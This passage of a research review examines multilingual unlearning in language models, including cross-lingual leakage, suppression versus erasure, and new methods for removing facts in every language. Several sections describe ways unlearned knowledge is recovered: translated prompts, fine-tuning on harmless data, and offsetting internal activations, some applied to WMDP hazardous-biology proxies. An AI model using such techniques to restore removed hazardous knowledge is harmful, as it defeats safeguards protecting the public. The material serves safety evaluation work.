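Other pairs, such as Japanese and Korean, also affected each other strongly. Under ascent with a retain term, unlearning in Japanese cut the Korean score to 0.29, and unlearning in Korean cut the Japanese score to 0.34. Using a database of language features, Farashah and colleagues found that similarity in sentence structure predicted transfer better than similarity in sounds. The correlation was 0.35 to 0.40, so sentence structure explains at most 16 percent of the variation between pairs. They did not test whether a shared script predicts transfer.

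They also report that transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. With the KL version, unlearning in Russian cut the English score to 20 percent of its starting value, while unlearning in English cut the Russian score only to 38 percent. But their full results for the other two methods show almost the same effect in both directions. They describe transfer from Arabic to Farsi as marginal compared with the reverse, but the KL version still cut the Farsi score from 0.91 to 0.41. Overall, the pattern across languages was similar for all three methods, so direction probably matters less than which two languages are involved.

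Some of the apparent transfer is general damage. The KL version lowered the score for the authors the model was supposed to keep from 0.98 to 0.76 in English and from 0.97 to 0.79 in French, but only from 0.97 to 0.92 in Hindi. In French, the model therefore lost knowledge of some of these authors as well as the forgotten ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was targeted. After NPO, the score for the authors it was supposed to keep stayed at 0.91 or higher in every language.

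The scores are also easy to misread because they are averages per token. If the score for a 20-token answer falls from 0.96 to 0.68, the probability of the whole answer drops from 44 percent to less than 0.05 percent. A score that looks like mild forgetting may therefore mean that the model no longer produces the answer. However, most tokens in an answer are ordinary words, and a model can give them a high probability without knowing the fact.

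In the paper's sample answers about one author, Al-Kuwaiti, unlearning in English sometimes removed a fact in French too and sometimes didn't. After gradient ascent in English, the model wrongly said in French that he was born in Paris, so that fact was lost in both languages. The same model still correctly named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French about his awards. After NPO in English, the model gave the right birthplace in French. These samples are too few to show how often each outcome occurs.

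### Unlearning stereotypes

Farashah and colleagues also tried to remove national stereotypes that the model had learned in pretraining. They turned an existing collection of stereotypes into multiple-choice questions, such as which of four nationalities a "wealthy" person has, with "Unknown" as a fifth option. They trained the model to stop giving the stereotyped answer and to prefer "Unknown". Training in English substantially reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages, with both the KL version and NPO.

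This is much wider transfer than they found for the invented authors. They attribute it to representations that the languages share. But the training also differed, because it gave the model a new answer to prefer as well as an old one to avoid. Choosing "Unknown" when a question asks for a nationality is closer to a skill than a fact, and skills transfer more easily. The model may have learned to choose that option in every language and still hold the stereotypes. Its rate of stereotyped answers also varied by language before the training, which makes the amount of transfer hard to compare.

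Farashah and colleagues group dangerous instructions with stereotypes as harmful content that no single document teaches, but they tested only stereotypes. The details of a laboratory procedure are specific facts, and in that respect they are more like the facts about the invented authors.

### When the model read the fact in only one language

A fact may also reach a model in only one language, for example when a filter trained on English misses Russian documents. Lu and Koehn simulated this with false news in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety* (first posted in June 2024 and published at a conference in November 2025 as *Learn and Unlearn*).

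Researchers took 100 real news stories and added a false claim to each, for example that an exhibition of AI art in New York contained hidden messages meant to influence visitors. GPT-4o wrote 10,000 articles without the false claims and 2,000 with them. The researchers then trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B on the true articles in English and the false ones in a single language, a different one for each copy. The nine languages were English, four with a lot of text available for training (German, French, Chinese and Russian) and four with little (Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian).

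The false claims spread to other languages, but the models repeated them most often in the language of the false articles. When asked 100 questions in that language, the models repeated at least 60 of the claims. The paper reports that they repeated at least 20 when asked in English, whatever the language of the articles. This conflicts with its figure for Hausa, where the model repeated 82 claims in Hausa but no more than 11 in any other language. A model trained only on the true articles repeated almost none.

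Lu and Koehn then used gradient ascent with a retain term on newly written versions of the stories and stopped any run in which answers about the true news got more than 20 percent worse. When the false articles had been in English, unlearning in English removed 94 percent of the false answers in all languages. For false articles in other languages, the result depended on the language of the forget set. The table shows the change in the number of false answers.

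| Language of the forget set | Asked in English | Asked in the language of the false articles | Asked in other languages with a lot of text | Asked in other languages with little text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55%, then no further fall | −63% | smaller falls, and some rises |
| The language of the false articles | +11% | −97% | little change | −84% |
| Twenty unrelated languages | +30% | not reported | +25% | +117% |
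| Half English, half the language of the false articles | nearly all gone | nearly all gone | nearly all gone | nearly all gone |

Testing only in English would have shown a 90 percent fall and missed nearly half of the false answers in the original language. Lu and Koehn suggest that the models answered questions in French or German partly through English, but answered questions in Urdu or Javanese from what they had stored in the original language. In support, they found that the models often answered questions about the false claims in English when the question was in a language with a lot of text, and more often in the language of the false articles when it was in a language with less.

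They conclude that unlearning can push false information into other languages. The rises are consistent with a negative side effect of the kind in the formula above, but they don't prove that any information moved. The 117 percent rise also started from lower counts, so a few extra answers could account for much of it. Some of the falls may come from general damage to the model. In a version of the model trained to follow instructions, unlearning in the language of the false articles cut accuracy on general maths and science questions from 92 to 67 percent in English and from 77 to 30 percent in Chinese. A forget set that was half English caused almost no such loss, which makes the good result for that mixture more convincing.

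These results explain why Farashah and colleagues found that so much knowledge survived unlearning. When the model was trained on the false claims only in English, unlearning in English removed them from nearly every language. Farashah and colleagues had fine-tuned Aya on facts about invented authors in ten languages, and unlearning in English left those facts largely available in most of the others. Both studies used material added by fine-tuning, so neither shows how unlearning would work across languages for science that a model learned in pretraining.

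### A fact that survives in one language

Both studies scored each language separately and then compared the scores. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, argue that this can't show whether a model has lost a fact altogether. They invented 200 people, with details such as a birth year, a job and a hobby, and wrote 19 questions about each, 3,800 in all, in ten languages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the questions in eight languages: English, Chinese, German, Russian, Bengali, Hebrew, Tamil and Albanian. They then made it unlearn some of the facts in all eight at once. Spanish and Afrikaans were used only for testing. To judge an answer, they translated it into English and asked GPT-4o-mini whether it meant the same as the correct one.

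Suppose that after unlearning, the model can no longer say in seven of the languages that the invented Danielle Johnson dates from 1985, but still answers correctly in Albanian. The study gives each fact a forgetting score:

S = 1 − (number of languages in which the model answers correctly ÷ number of languages tested)

For this fact, S = 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. This looks like near-complete forgetting, but anyone who can translate the question into Albanian can still get the year.

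The main version of the Knowledge Separability Score (KSS) is the probability that a randomly chosen fact from the forget set has a higher S than a randomly chosen fact from the retain set, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means that every fact in the forget set has a higher S than every fact in the retain set, and 0.5 means that neither set tends to have a higher S.

The Knowledge Persistence Score (KPS) starts from the facts that the model gets wrong in one language, called the base language, and checks whether they survive in others:

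KPS = average, over the other languages, of the share of those facts that the model answers correctly there

If Danielle Johnson's birth year were the only fact in the forget set and English were the base language, the share would be 1 in Albanian and 0 in the six other languages, so KPS would be 1/7, or about 0.14.

An example with eight facts makes the difference between the scores clearer. In model A, each fact survives in only one language, a different one for each fact. In model B, one fact survives in all eight languages, and the other seven are gone from all of them. For KSS, assume that both models still know every fact in the retain set.

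| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in each language | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Facts available to someone who tries all eight languages | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| KSS | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| KPS, from any base language | 0.14 | 0 |

Averaging accuracy across languages gives 12.5 percent for both models, so it doesn't show that model A leaks everything. KSS even ranks model A higher, because S is also an average over languages. Only KPS detects the leakage, but its value for model A looks small because KPS is an average too.

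### What persisted after NPO

Hwang and colleagues unlearned 1, 3 or 5 percent of the facts. The table gives KPS after NPO, averaged over the eight possible base languages, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Share of facts unlearned | Survival in the held-out languages | Survival in the other seven languages used in unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.13) | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.18) |
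| 3% | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.44) |
| 5% | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.19) | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.40) |

Although the forget set covered all eight languages, on average up to 44 percent of the facts the model lost in one language survived in the others. Persistence in the held-out languages looks better, ranging from 0.05 to 0.20. It seems odd that facts would survive more often in languages included in the unlearning than in held-out ones.

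The model probably never knew the facts as well in Spanish and Afrikaans. It was trained on them in the eight other languages, so its answers in the two held-out languages relied on what transferred. Figures in the paper that appear to describe the model before unlearning support this. In the 1 percent setting, they give an average KPS of 0.19 in the held-out languages and 0.63 in the others. NPO reduced KPS from 0.19 to 0.10 in the held-out languages, a fall of about half, and from 0.63 to 0.15 in the others, a fall of about three quarters. The fall was also proportionally smaller in the held-out languages in the 5 percent setting, but not in the 3 percent setting. The starting figures are unstable because the model got few facts wrong before unlearning. Since KPS may have started low in a held-out language, a low score after unlearning doesn't show that unlearning reached that language.

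The same weakness affects KSS. After NPO on 1 percent of the facts, KSS based on the model's answers was 0.91 in the eight languages used in unlearning and 0.66 in the held-out ones. The lower score could mean that, in Spanish, the forgotten facts survived or the model also didn't know many of the facts it was supposed to keep.

KPS was lowest, between 0.05 and 0.17, when English was the base language. Facts that the model had lost in English were usually lost in the other languages too. With Tamil as the base, KPS reached 0.44. English is probably the model's strongest language, so a fact it can't give in English is likely to be thoroughly lost. KPS counts every wrong answer as a forgotten fact, but a wrong answer in Tamil may only reflect the model's weak Tamil.

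Unlearning more facts generally left more knowledge in other languages, though the training settings may be part of the reason. For 5 percent of the facts, Hwang and colleagues used a learning rate about a third as large as for 1 percent, so each training step was smaller. The choice of method mattered more. With plain gradient ascent on 5 percent of the facts, KPS among the eight languages was 0.88, so a fact lost in one language nearly always survived in another.

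Pruning, which deletes the parts of the network that respond most to the forget set, gave the lowest KPS, 0.22. But a low KPS can also come from damage, because a model that has lost knowledge in general will fail in every language. A second version of KSS tests for this by checking whether the facts with the highest forgetting scores are mostly in the forget set. On 1 percent of the facts, using the models' probabilities for the correct answers, NPO scored 0.88 on this version and pruning scored 0.12, because pruning had removed many facts that the model was supposed to keep.

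The held-out languages, Spanish and Afrikaans, both use the Latin alphabet and belong to the same broad family as English, so the results are weak evidence about a held-out language such as Arabic. People's names also stayed in Latin letters in every translation, which gave all ten languages some shared tokens and may have helped the facts spread. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, KPS after NPO on 1 percent of the facts was 0.08 in the held-out languages and 0.10 in the others, so the gap nearly disappeared.

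KPS also doesn't show how many facts a determined user could recover. With English as the base and 1 percent of the facts unlearned, KPS averaged 0.07 over the seven other languages. If the same facts survived in every language, 7 percent of the facts lost in English would still be available in another language. If each language kept different facts, as in model A, the figure would be 49 percent. With 5 percent of the facts unlearned, the average was 0.17, so the figure could be anywhere from 17 to 100 percent. The paper doesn't report the share of facts that survive in at least one language, which would be more useful than KPS for judging a safeguard because a user who can translate needs only one language that works.

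## Whether unlearning erases a fact or only blocks access to it

A model that can no longer state a fact in English may have lost it, or may still store it without being able to express it. A stored fact can come back, so a low test score is much less reassuring in the second case. Nearly all the multilingual evidence comes from tests on facts about invented authors, though one small set of results uses WMDP's proxy questions about hazardous biology.

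### Tests for suppression and erasure

A workable definition of erasure compares the unlearned model with a reference model that had the same training but never saw the fact. Unlearning has only suppressed the fact if the unlearned model answers correctly more often than the reference model on some test that supplies no information about the fact. It has erased the fact if no such test exists. The comparison is needed because models can guess correctly. For example, a model that has never read about the fictional Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti may well guess that he was born in Kuwait City.

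A single test that recovers a fact is enough to show that unlearning suppressed it rather than erased it. Erasure is harder to establish because another test might succeed even after many have failed. Unlearning can also erase part of what a model knew about an author and block access to the rest.

| Test | Result that points to suppression | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in other words | The answer returns in some wordings | One awkward wording can make a model fail on a fact it knows |
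| Ask in another language | The answer appears there | The model may have learned a separate copy in that language |
| Compare internal activity before and after unlearning | Only the last steps before the answer changed | Similar activity doesn't prove that the model retrieves the fact |
| Fine-tune on other facts | The answer returns | The extra training may improve the model's guesses |
| Offset the average change that unlearning made to internal activity | The answer returns | Researchers may choose settings that suit the test questions |

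Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, built such a reference. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on facts about events after its release, such as Hurricane Helene, and matched each with a similar fact that the model should keep, such as one about Hurricane Milton. The reference model learned only the facts to keep. The researchers asked about every fact in four wordings and ten languages, because failure on one wording is weak evidence of forgetting. Across six unlearning methods, forgetting was incomplete in other languages when the aim was to remove a fact everywhere, and it spread to other languages when the aim was to block the fact in only one. The facts were harmless, and the model learned them through fine-tuning.

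### Learning, unlearning and asking in five languages

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what happens inside the model. They translated TOFU, the set of 200 invented authors, into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. German shares both its script and its language family with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. They then independently varied the language in which a model learned about the authors, the language in which it unlearned two of them, and the language in which they asked it about those two.

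The experiments used two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. The main unlearning method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), the technique from which NPO derives. It trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I'm not certain about that" over the correct answer, while a penalty limits changes to its predictions about the other authors. A separate language model scored each reply by judging whether the reply and the correct answer implied each other. Human readers agreed with 89 percent of its judgements.

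The first experiment simulates a developer who unlearns in the wrong language. Each row below is a copy of Qwen that learned about the authors in only one language. Xiang and colleagues questioned each copy in that language and scored it from 0 to 100. The last five columns show how much the score changed after unlearning in each language. All figures are averaged over five random choices of authors.

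| Language of learning and asking | Before unlearning | Unlearned in English | In German | In Turkish | In Russian | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −17 | −16 | −13 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −86 | −8 | −10 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −29 | −95 | −16 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −11 | −3 | −90 | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +2 | −77 |

Unlearning worked well only in the language in which the model had learned the fact. In other languages, script clearly mattered, since unlearning in English lowered scores by 55 points in Turkish and 41 in German but by only 10 in Russian and not at all in Chinese. Xiang and colleagues conclude that language family matters too, and that transfer is strongest between languages that share both. The evidence for language family is weaker, because Turkish is unrelated to English yet its scores fell at least as far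 as German's, and the margins of error for Russian and Chinese touch.

They also report that unlearning transfers more strongly to other languages when it is done in English or Chinese, which make up a large share of the pretraining text. The table supports this only for English. Unlearning in Chinese changed results in the other languages by only 3 to 17 points, less than unlearning in German did in every case. Because only English fits the pattern, it is hard to separate the effect of the amount of pretraining text from other effects specific to English in these models.

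In the second experiment, the models learned about the authors in all five languages and then unlearned two of the authors in English only. This is closer to the situation of a real multilingual model, which may have been trained on the same material in several languages.

| | English | Turkish | German | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 95 | 92 | 95 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen, after | 7 | 43 | 50 | 78 | 92 |
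| Gemma, before | 92 | 82 | 97 | 97 | 90 |
| Gemma, after | 0 | 6 | 27 | 58 | 79 |

Both models retained most of their earlier knowledge in Chinese, although testing only in English would have made both runs look successful. The Gemma figures come from a single run, so small differences between the models mean little. General damage doesn't explain the Qwen results, because Qwen's scores on the authors it was supposed to keep fell by no more than 3 points in any language.

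Adding languages to the forget set reduced leakage. When Qwen unlearned in English, Chinese and Russian together, its German score fell to 11 and its Turkish score to 17, although the forget set contained neither language. Unlearning in English, German and Turkish left scores of 34 in Russian and 42 in Chinese. With all five languages in the forget set, no score was above 1. Scores this low show that the model doesn't answer direct questions, but they don't show that the facts were erased.

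The copy of Qwen that learned the authors in Turkish scored only 11 when asked in English, yet unlearning in English removed more than half of its Turkish answers. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the model finds the fact when asked in English but fails to put the answer into English. To check, they asked in one language and told the model to reply in the language of learning. A model that had learned the authors in English scored 11 on German questions when it had to answer in German, and 61 points more when told to answer in English. Language pairs with larger gains from this change also tended to show more transfer of unlearning, although the correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

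An evaluator who tests for leakage by asking a question in German and grading the German answer may conclude that the knowledge is almost entirely absent from a model that could have answered the same question in English.

### Where in the model the change falls

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token in the prompt, called a hidden state. Xiang and colleagues compared these states at the last token of a question, just before the model starts to answer. They measured how closely two states point in the same direction, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

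They first compared one model's internal states for an English question and its translations. In the early and middle layers, the states were about as similar after unlearning as before it. The states differed mainly in the later layers, where the model turns what it has computed into words of a particular language. They then compared the states for the same question in the same language before and after unlearning. The states were almost unchanged through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and then their similarity dropped sharply. Chinese was a partial exception, with a somewhat larger change in the middle layers.

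If the early and middle layers do the processing that languages share, as the research on common concepts suggests, unlearning left that processing mostly intact and changed how the model expresses the result. A question in another language can therefore pass through these layers and may still produce an answer. This also suggests changing the earlier layers instead, which some removal methods try.

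The measurements are suggestive rather than conclusive, and Xiang and colleagues interpret them cautiously. Hidden states in these models look alike even for unrelated questions, so only relative changes in similarity are informative. High similarity also doesn't show that a model is retrieving a fact. The training method itself makes a change in the late layers likely, because DPO rewards the model for saying that it doesn't know, and the model can learn to do that without changing the earlier layers.

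The comparison with the original Qwen is the weakest part of the case. The researchers expected successful unlearning to return the hidden states to roughly where they were before the model had learned about any of the authors. The states stayed well away from there, which the researchers took as a sign that the knowledge remained. But the unlearned model was supposed to retain what it knew about 198 other authors, so it had good reason to differ from a model never trained on TOFU. The right comparison would have been a model fine-tuned on only those 198, which the study didn't include.

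### How much came back

The most direct evidence comes from Xiang and colleagues' final experiment. They estimated the average change that unlearning makes to a model's internal activity, using authors other than the forgotten ones. They then offset that change in the unlearned model and measured how many of the forgotten answers returned. Because the estimate came from other authors, it couldn't have supplied the answers.

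About 50 percent of the lost knowledge returned in Qwen and about 90 percent in Gemma. Random changes of the same size restored much less, and did so less consistently. The estimate came from English questions alone but also restored answers in the other four languages. An estimate from Chinese questions worked too, with Qwen's best recovery scores ranging from 38 percent in Russian to 68 percent in English.

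DPO may be unusually easy to reverse, since it teaches something close to refusal. The researchers therefore repeated the test on Gemma with two methods that do not teach the model an alternative reply. The best scores ranged from 42 to 81 percent after gradient ascent and from 51 to 69 percent after NPO. Both ranges are well below the 90 percent for DPO, as expected if part of the DPO result was a learned habit of saying "I don't know", but they are still far too high for the facts to have been erased.

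These figures are upper bounds. Xiang and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on the same questions they used for scoring, to find the most that a determined adversary could extract. Each language has only 40 such questions, so some of the recovery may come from luck in the choice of settings. The random changes used settings chosen for the real ones, which biases the comparison slightly further in favor of the real changes. The adversary would also need access to the model's internals, which is available to anyone who downloads an open-weight model but not to users of a hosted one.

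### Does one direction mean one block?

Xiang and colleagues infer that unlearning adds a suppression signal that doesn't depend on language. A correction worked out from English questions helped in both English and Chinese. If unlearning had blocked each language in its own way, the correction would have done little in Chinese, so the blocks must have a good deal in common.

Their own transfer results seem to conflict with this. If the signal worked the same way in every language, unlearning in English should block the knowledge in every language, but it lowered Qwen's score in Chinese only from 100 to 92. One possible explanation is that unlearning pushes internal activity the same way in every language, but training on English text triggers that push mainly for questions in English and similar languages. A developer would then still have to unlearn in each language, and someone with access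 to the model's internals could undo the unlearning in all of them at once.

The signal shared across the five languages might instead be a reaction to the form of TOFU's questions, which follow a few patterns that the translations keep closely parallel. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless text restored the forgotten answers when the text consisted of questions with the same sentence structure about different people, but not when it covered the same people in a different format. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had pointed to the topic of the text as the main factor, so the matter isn't settled. A reaction to question form would still count as suppression, since the answers were in the model, but it would give less reason to expect the same result for virology that the model had read in journal articles.

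Some of the recovered answers may be guesses. Offsetting the change moves the model back towards the version that had learned all 200 authors, which answers confidently in the right style. Some confident guesses will be right, as with the man named Al-Kuwaiti. The random changes rule out part of this explanation. A full check would apply the same correction to a model that had learned only the other 198 authors and count its correct answers about the two it had never read about. A recovery of 90 percent is surely too high to be guesswork, but the 38 percent in Russian could include a fair amount of it.

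The result doesn't show that the languages share one copy of each fact, because a shared block could prevent access to five separate copies as well as to one. It also doesn't show what happened to the half of Qwen's knowledge that didn't return. Unlearning may have erased that half or blocked it in some other way.

### Facts from pretraining

Models learn hazardous science in pretraining, and Xiang and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to knowledge learned that way. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) gives some reason to expect a difference. It compares pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge in models that handle images as well as text. The researchers matched real faces and landmarks with invented ones, which the models learned by fine-tuning. Under the same unlearning, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed much more quickly. The researchers argue that invented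 facts are fairly isolated in a model, while pretrained facts are entangled with other knowledge. *PULSE* (2025), another benchmark for such models, tests pretrained knowledge separately for the same reason, using celebrities that a model already recognises.

Because models forget pretrained facts more slowly, unlearning is probably more likely to suppress these facts without erasing them. A developer who has to train more aggressively to remove entangled knowledge has more reason to stop once the answers disappear, well before anyone can be sure the knowledge is gone. Results in English are consistent with this. Deeb and Roger's relearning test recovered most of the accuracy that models had on pretraining facts before unlearning, and Doshi and Stickland found that further training on harmless data undid unlearning and restored hazardous biological capabilities.

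So suppression is not limited to fine-tuned facts. However, Xiang and colleagues' finding of a common direction across languages has not been tested on pretrained facts. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) used translated prompts to extract personal data that models had apparently memorised from English web pages. The attacks were more successful on the more multilingual models. These results give some indirect support for shared access across languages, though none of the models had undergone unlearning.

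### WMDP questions in other languages

WMDP is the natural benchmark for testing pretrained knowledge because, as Pan and Wang point out, an ordinary model can already answer many of its questions without fine-tuning. Asking those questions in other languages after unlearning would show directly whether this proxy for hazardous knowledge leaks across languages.

Searches of preprints turn up one study that put translated questions to unlearned models. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used a commercial language model to translate the biology questions, as one of several ways of rephrasing them. They tested models that other groups had already unlearned. The fullest results are for Zephyr-7B after RMU, the method Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP. RMU scrambles a model's internal activity on the forget set.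 The researchers also tested Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing scores 25.

| Model and method | In English | In translation | Languages of translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.7 | 26.2 to 30.9 | Arabic, Bengali, Czech, Farsi, French, German, Hindi, Korean, Telugu, Turkish, Vietnamese |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 27.7 | 27.7 to 27.9 | Farsi, German, Korean |
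| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 30.2 | 30.4 to 36.2 | Farsi, German, Korean |
| Mistral-7B, ELM | 28.9 | 28.4 to 29.5 | Farsi, German, Korean |

Translation restored almost nothing. The largest gain was 6 points, for Farsi after ELM, and a second table in the paper lists that score as 32.8 rather than 36.2. With three other methods, tested on versions of Llama 3, translation added at most 1.5 points. Zephyr scored 66.5 percent in English before unlearning, so it had plenty of knowledge to recover. On its face, this is a much better result than those in the TOFU studies, where unlearning in English left most of the knowledge intact in distant languages.

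How much a model's score in another language reveals after unlearning depends on how well the model did in that language before. Zephyr, Mistral 7B and the original Llama 3 were all built mainly for English. If Zephyr could answer only 30 percent of the Korean questions before unlearning, a score of 29.5 percent afterwards would not show whether the knowledge had leaked. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem in a test of 100 harmful requests in English and five other languages. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would reproduce copyrighted song lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics.

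Smaller doubts remain about the translations and the scores. The translating model was told to return the original text where it couldn't translate, so some questions may have stayed in English. Llama 3 after RMU scored 27.73 percent in English, German and Korean. Choosing nearly the same letter whatever the question would explain the identical scores, and in that case they give no information about what the model still stores. Zephyr after RMU gave a usable letter for only 37 percent of the English questions, so Jang and colleagues scored the rest from the probabilities it assigned to the four options. When it did give a usable letter, it was right 39 percent of the time in English and 42 percent in French, so a little knowledge seems to have remained in both languages.

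The two methods also performed differently on other tests. Jang and colleagues recovered much of the biology from ELM models with a different prompt change that supplied no biology, so ELM had suppressed at least that much rather than erased it. RMU withstood their other prompts. Jang and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read the right answer from the hidden states, and found nothing useful after RMU.

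RMU therefore passed the tests of wording, translation and internal activity, but it failed the test of further training. It was one of two methods that Doshi and Stickland reversed by training on harmless data. By the definition above, RMU had suppressed the biology knowledge. Translation didn't recover that knowledge, at least in the models tested, which may have known little biology in those languages in the first place.

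## Methods for removing a fact in every language at once

Translating a forget set into every language a model supports would be slow and costly, and for weapons-related material it would also create more copies of dangerous text. Researchers have tried three ways to make unlearning work across languages. A developer can train the model to unlearn in several languages in one run, subtract from the weights whatever representation of a fact the languages share, or change only the layers where the model processes different languages most similarly. All the tests used harmless material, and the closest to hazardous science was a set of high-school chemistry questions.

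### Unlearning in several languages together

Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, trained the multilingual model BLOOM to unlearn a set of sentences using only the English versions. Its ability to complete the same sentences in other languages barely fell. Their remedy, LINGTEA, needs the sentences to be unlearned in every target language. Training uses one randomly chosen language for each text, so a run takes about as long as unlearning in one language.

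LINGTEA forgets by gradient ascent. What is new is the retain term, which depends on how well the model knows each language:

retain loss = κ × (difference from the original model's predictions) + (1 − κ) × (ordinary prediction loss)

Here κ is the average probability that the original model gave to the tokens of a text in the retain set. Suppose it is 0.6 for a Spanish text and 0.1 for a Telugu one. The model then mostly learns to match its original predictions on the Spanish text, but mostly learns from the text itself in Telugu, because its original predictions there are poor.

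The main test used 32 sentences, each in ten languages. The score is how often the model's top guess for the next token is right. The table shows scores for the largest BLOOM model tested, which has 3 billion parameters. The five high-resource languages, which had plenty of training text, include French and Arabic, and the four low-resource ones include Telugu and Swahili.

| | Forget set: English | High-resource | Low-resource | Other sentences: English | High-resource | Low-resource |
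|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 35.8% | 35.1% | 27.2% | 36.6% | 35.7% | 27.0% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 25.5% | 24.1% | 15.0% | 35.6% | 34.5% | 25.2% |
| LINGTEA | 17.8% | 21.0% | 17.0% | 35.5% | 34.9% | 24.9% |
| LINGTEA, one language at a time | 13.8% | 13.4% | 9.2% | 35.7% | 35.5% | 26.9% |

LINGTEA removed more of the targeted knowledge than the simpler baseline in English, but slightly less in the low-resource languages, which its adjustable retain term was meant to help. Unlearning one language at a time worked best in every language, so unlearning them all in a single run saves time but removes less.

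A more basic problem with this test is that there is no sign the model had memorised the 32 sentences in the forget set. Before unlearning, it predicted them no better than other sentences. A model that had never seen them would probably score about 36 percent in English. Pushing the score down to 17.8 percent trains the model to avoid certain sentences, which is different from removing something it knew.

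A second test used 32 facts like "Paris is the capital of France" in nine languages. The model did know many of these. LINGTEA cut its accuracy on them from 50.0 to 19.8 percent in English and from 24.4 to 6.3 percent in five other high-resource languages, without lowering its accuracy on other facts. With XGLM-564M, a smaller multilingual model, English accuracy fell only from 28.1 to 25.0 percent.

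The researchers also enlarged the forget set to as many as 128 sentences and found that accuracy on it fell no further. They suspect the number of languages makes the task harder, since each added sentence comes in ten languages. A forget set for virology would be far larger than 128 sentences.

Choi and colleagues tested only languages that were in the forget set, so their results don't show whether joint unlearning carries over to other languages. The later tests on invented people and authors suggest that it partly does, mostly between languages that share an alphabet.

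### Subtracting what the languages share

In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Lizzo and Heck tested UNLEARN, a method they had introduced in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024). UNLEARN treats a fact as a set of directions in the model's weights, known as a subspace, and edits the weights directly to remove those directions.

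To find the directions, the developer starts from random weights and trains one layer at a time on the facts to forget, with all other layers frozen. This produces a matrix T for each layer. Some of T also supports knowledge that the model should keep. The developer therefore finds the directions for related facts in the same way and removes from T whatever the two have in common, using a variant of the Gram–Schmidt process, a standard way to make one direction independent of another. The result is T′. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), which uses the same method, writes the final step as:

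W′ = W − αT′ − (1 − α)T

W is the layer's original weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses.

Suppose a layer has only two weights, W = (5, 6), with all numbers here made up for illustration. Training on facts about an invented author gives T = (3, 4), and training on facts about real authors gives the direction (1, 0). The part of T along (1, 0) is (3, 0), and removing it leaves T′ = (0, 4). With α = 1, the developer subtracts only T′ and gets (5, 2), which leaves the first weight, which knowledge of real authors depends on, unchanged. With α = 0, the developer subtracts all of T and gets (2, 2), which removes more knowledge of the invented author but also damages knowledge of the real ones.

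The same comparison can separate the weight changes that languages share from those specific to each language. Suppose a layer has three weights, and learning the author's birthplace adds (4, 2, 0) in English and (4, 0, 2) in Spanish. The shared part is (4, 0, 0), the English remainder is (0, 2, 0) and the Spanish remainder is (0, 0, 2). Suppose also that the model can name the birthplace in a language only if the shared part and that language's remainder add up to at least 5. Both languages start at 6. Subtracting the shared part leaves 2 in each, so the model loses the fact in both. Subtracting the English remainder leaves 4 in English and 6 in Spanish, so the model loses only the English answer.

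Lizzo and Heck report this pattern in their real experiment. When they removed the shared part, the model passed their test of forgetting in every language. When they removed one language's remainder, it forgot the facts in that language but hardly at all in the others. Their abstract says that removing the shared part "harms all languages", but this refers to the loss of the facts, and general ability stayed strong. The remainder may hold no part of the facts and instead help the model read and write that language. The modest loss of general ability in that language is consistent with this. They found the shared part by comparing all the languages they tested, so a developer would need translations of the forget set to repeat this. The experiment doesn't show whether the removal reaches a language left out of the comparison.

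### How the other algorithms compared

Lizzo and Heck also compared UNLEARN with six other methods, making each model forget 10 percent of TOFU's invented authors. They used seven language variants: English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi, Chinese, and both Hindi and Chinese written in Latin letters.

They used two scores from TOFU. Utility combines nine measures of what the model can still do. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test. The figures make sense only if the test compares the unlearned model with one that never learned the forgotten authors, as in TOFU itself. The paper says the comparison is with the original model, but then the original would score 1, and it scores almost 0. A p-value above 0.1, the researchers' threshold for success, means that the test finds no significant difference between the unlearned model and the one that never learned those authors. The table gives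 the results for Llama 3 after unlearning in English only.

| Method | Utility in English | Forget quality in English | Utility in Spanish | Forget quality in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.62 | below 0.001 | 0.59 | below 0.001 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | below 0.001 | 0.00 | below 0.001 |
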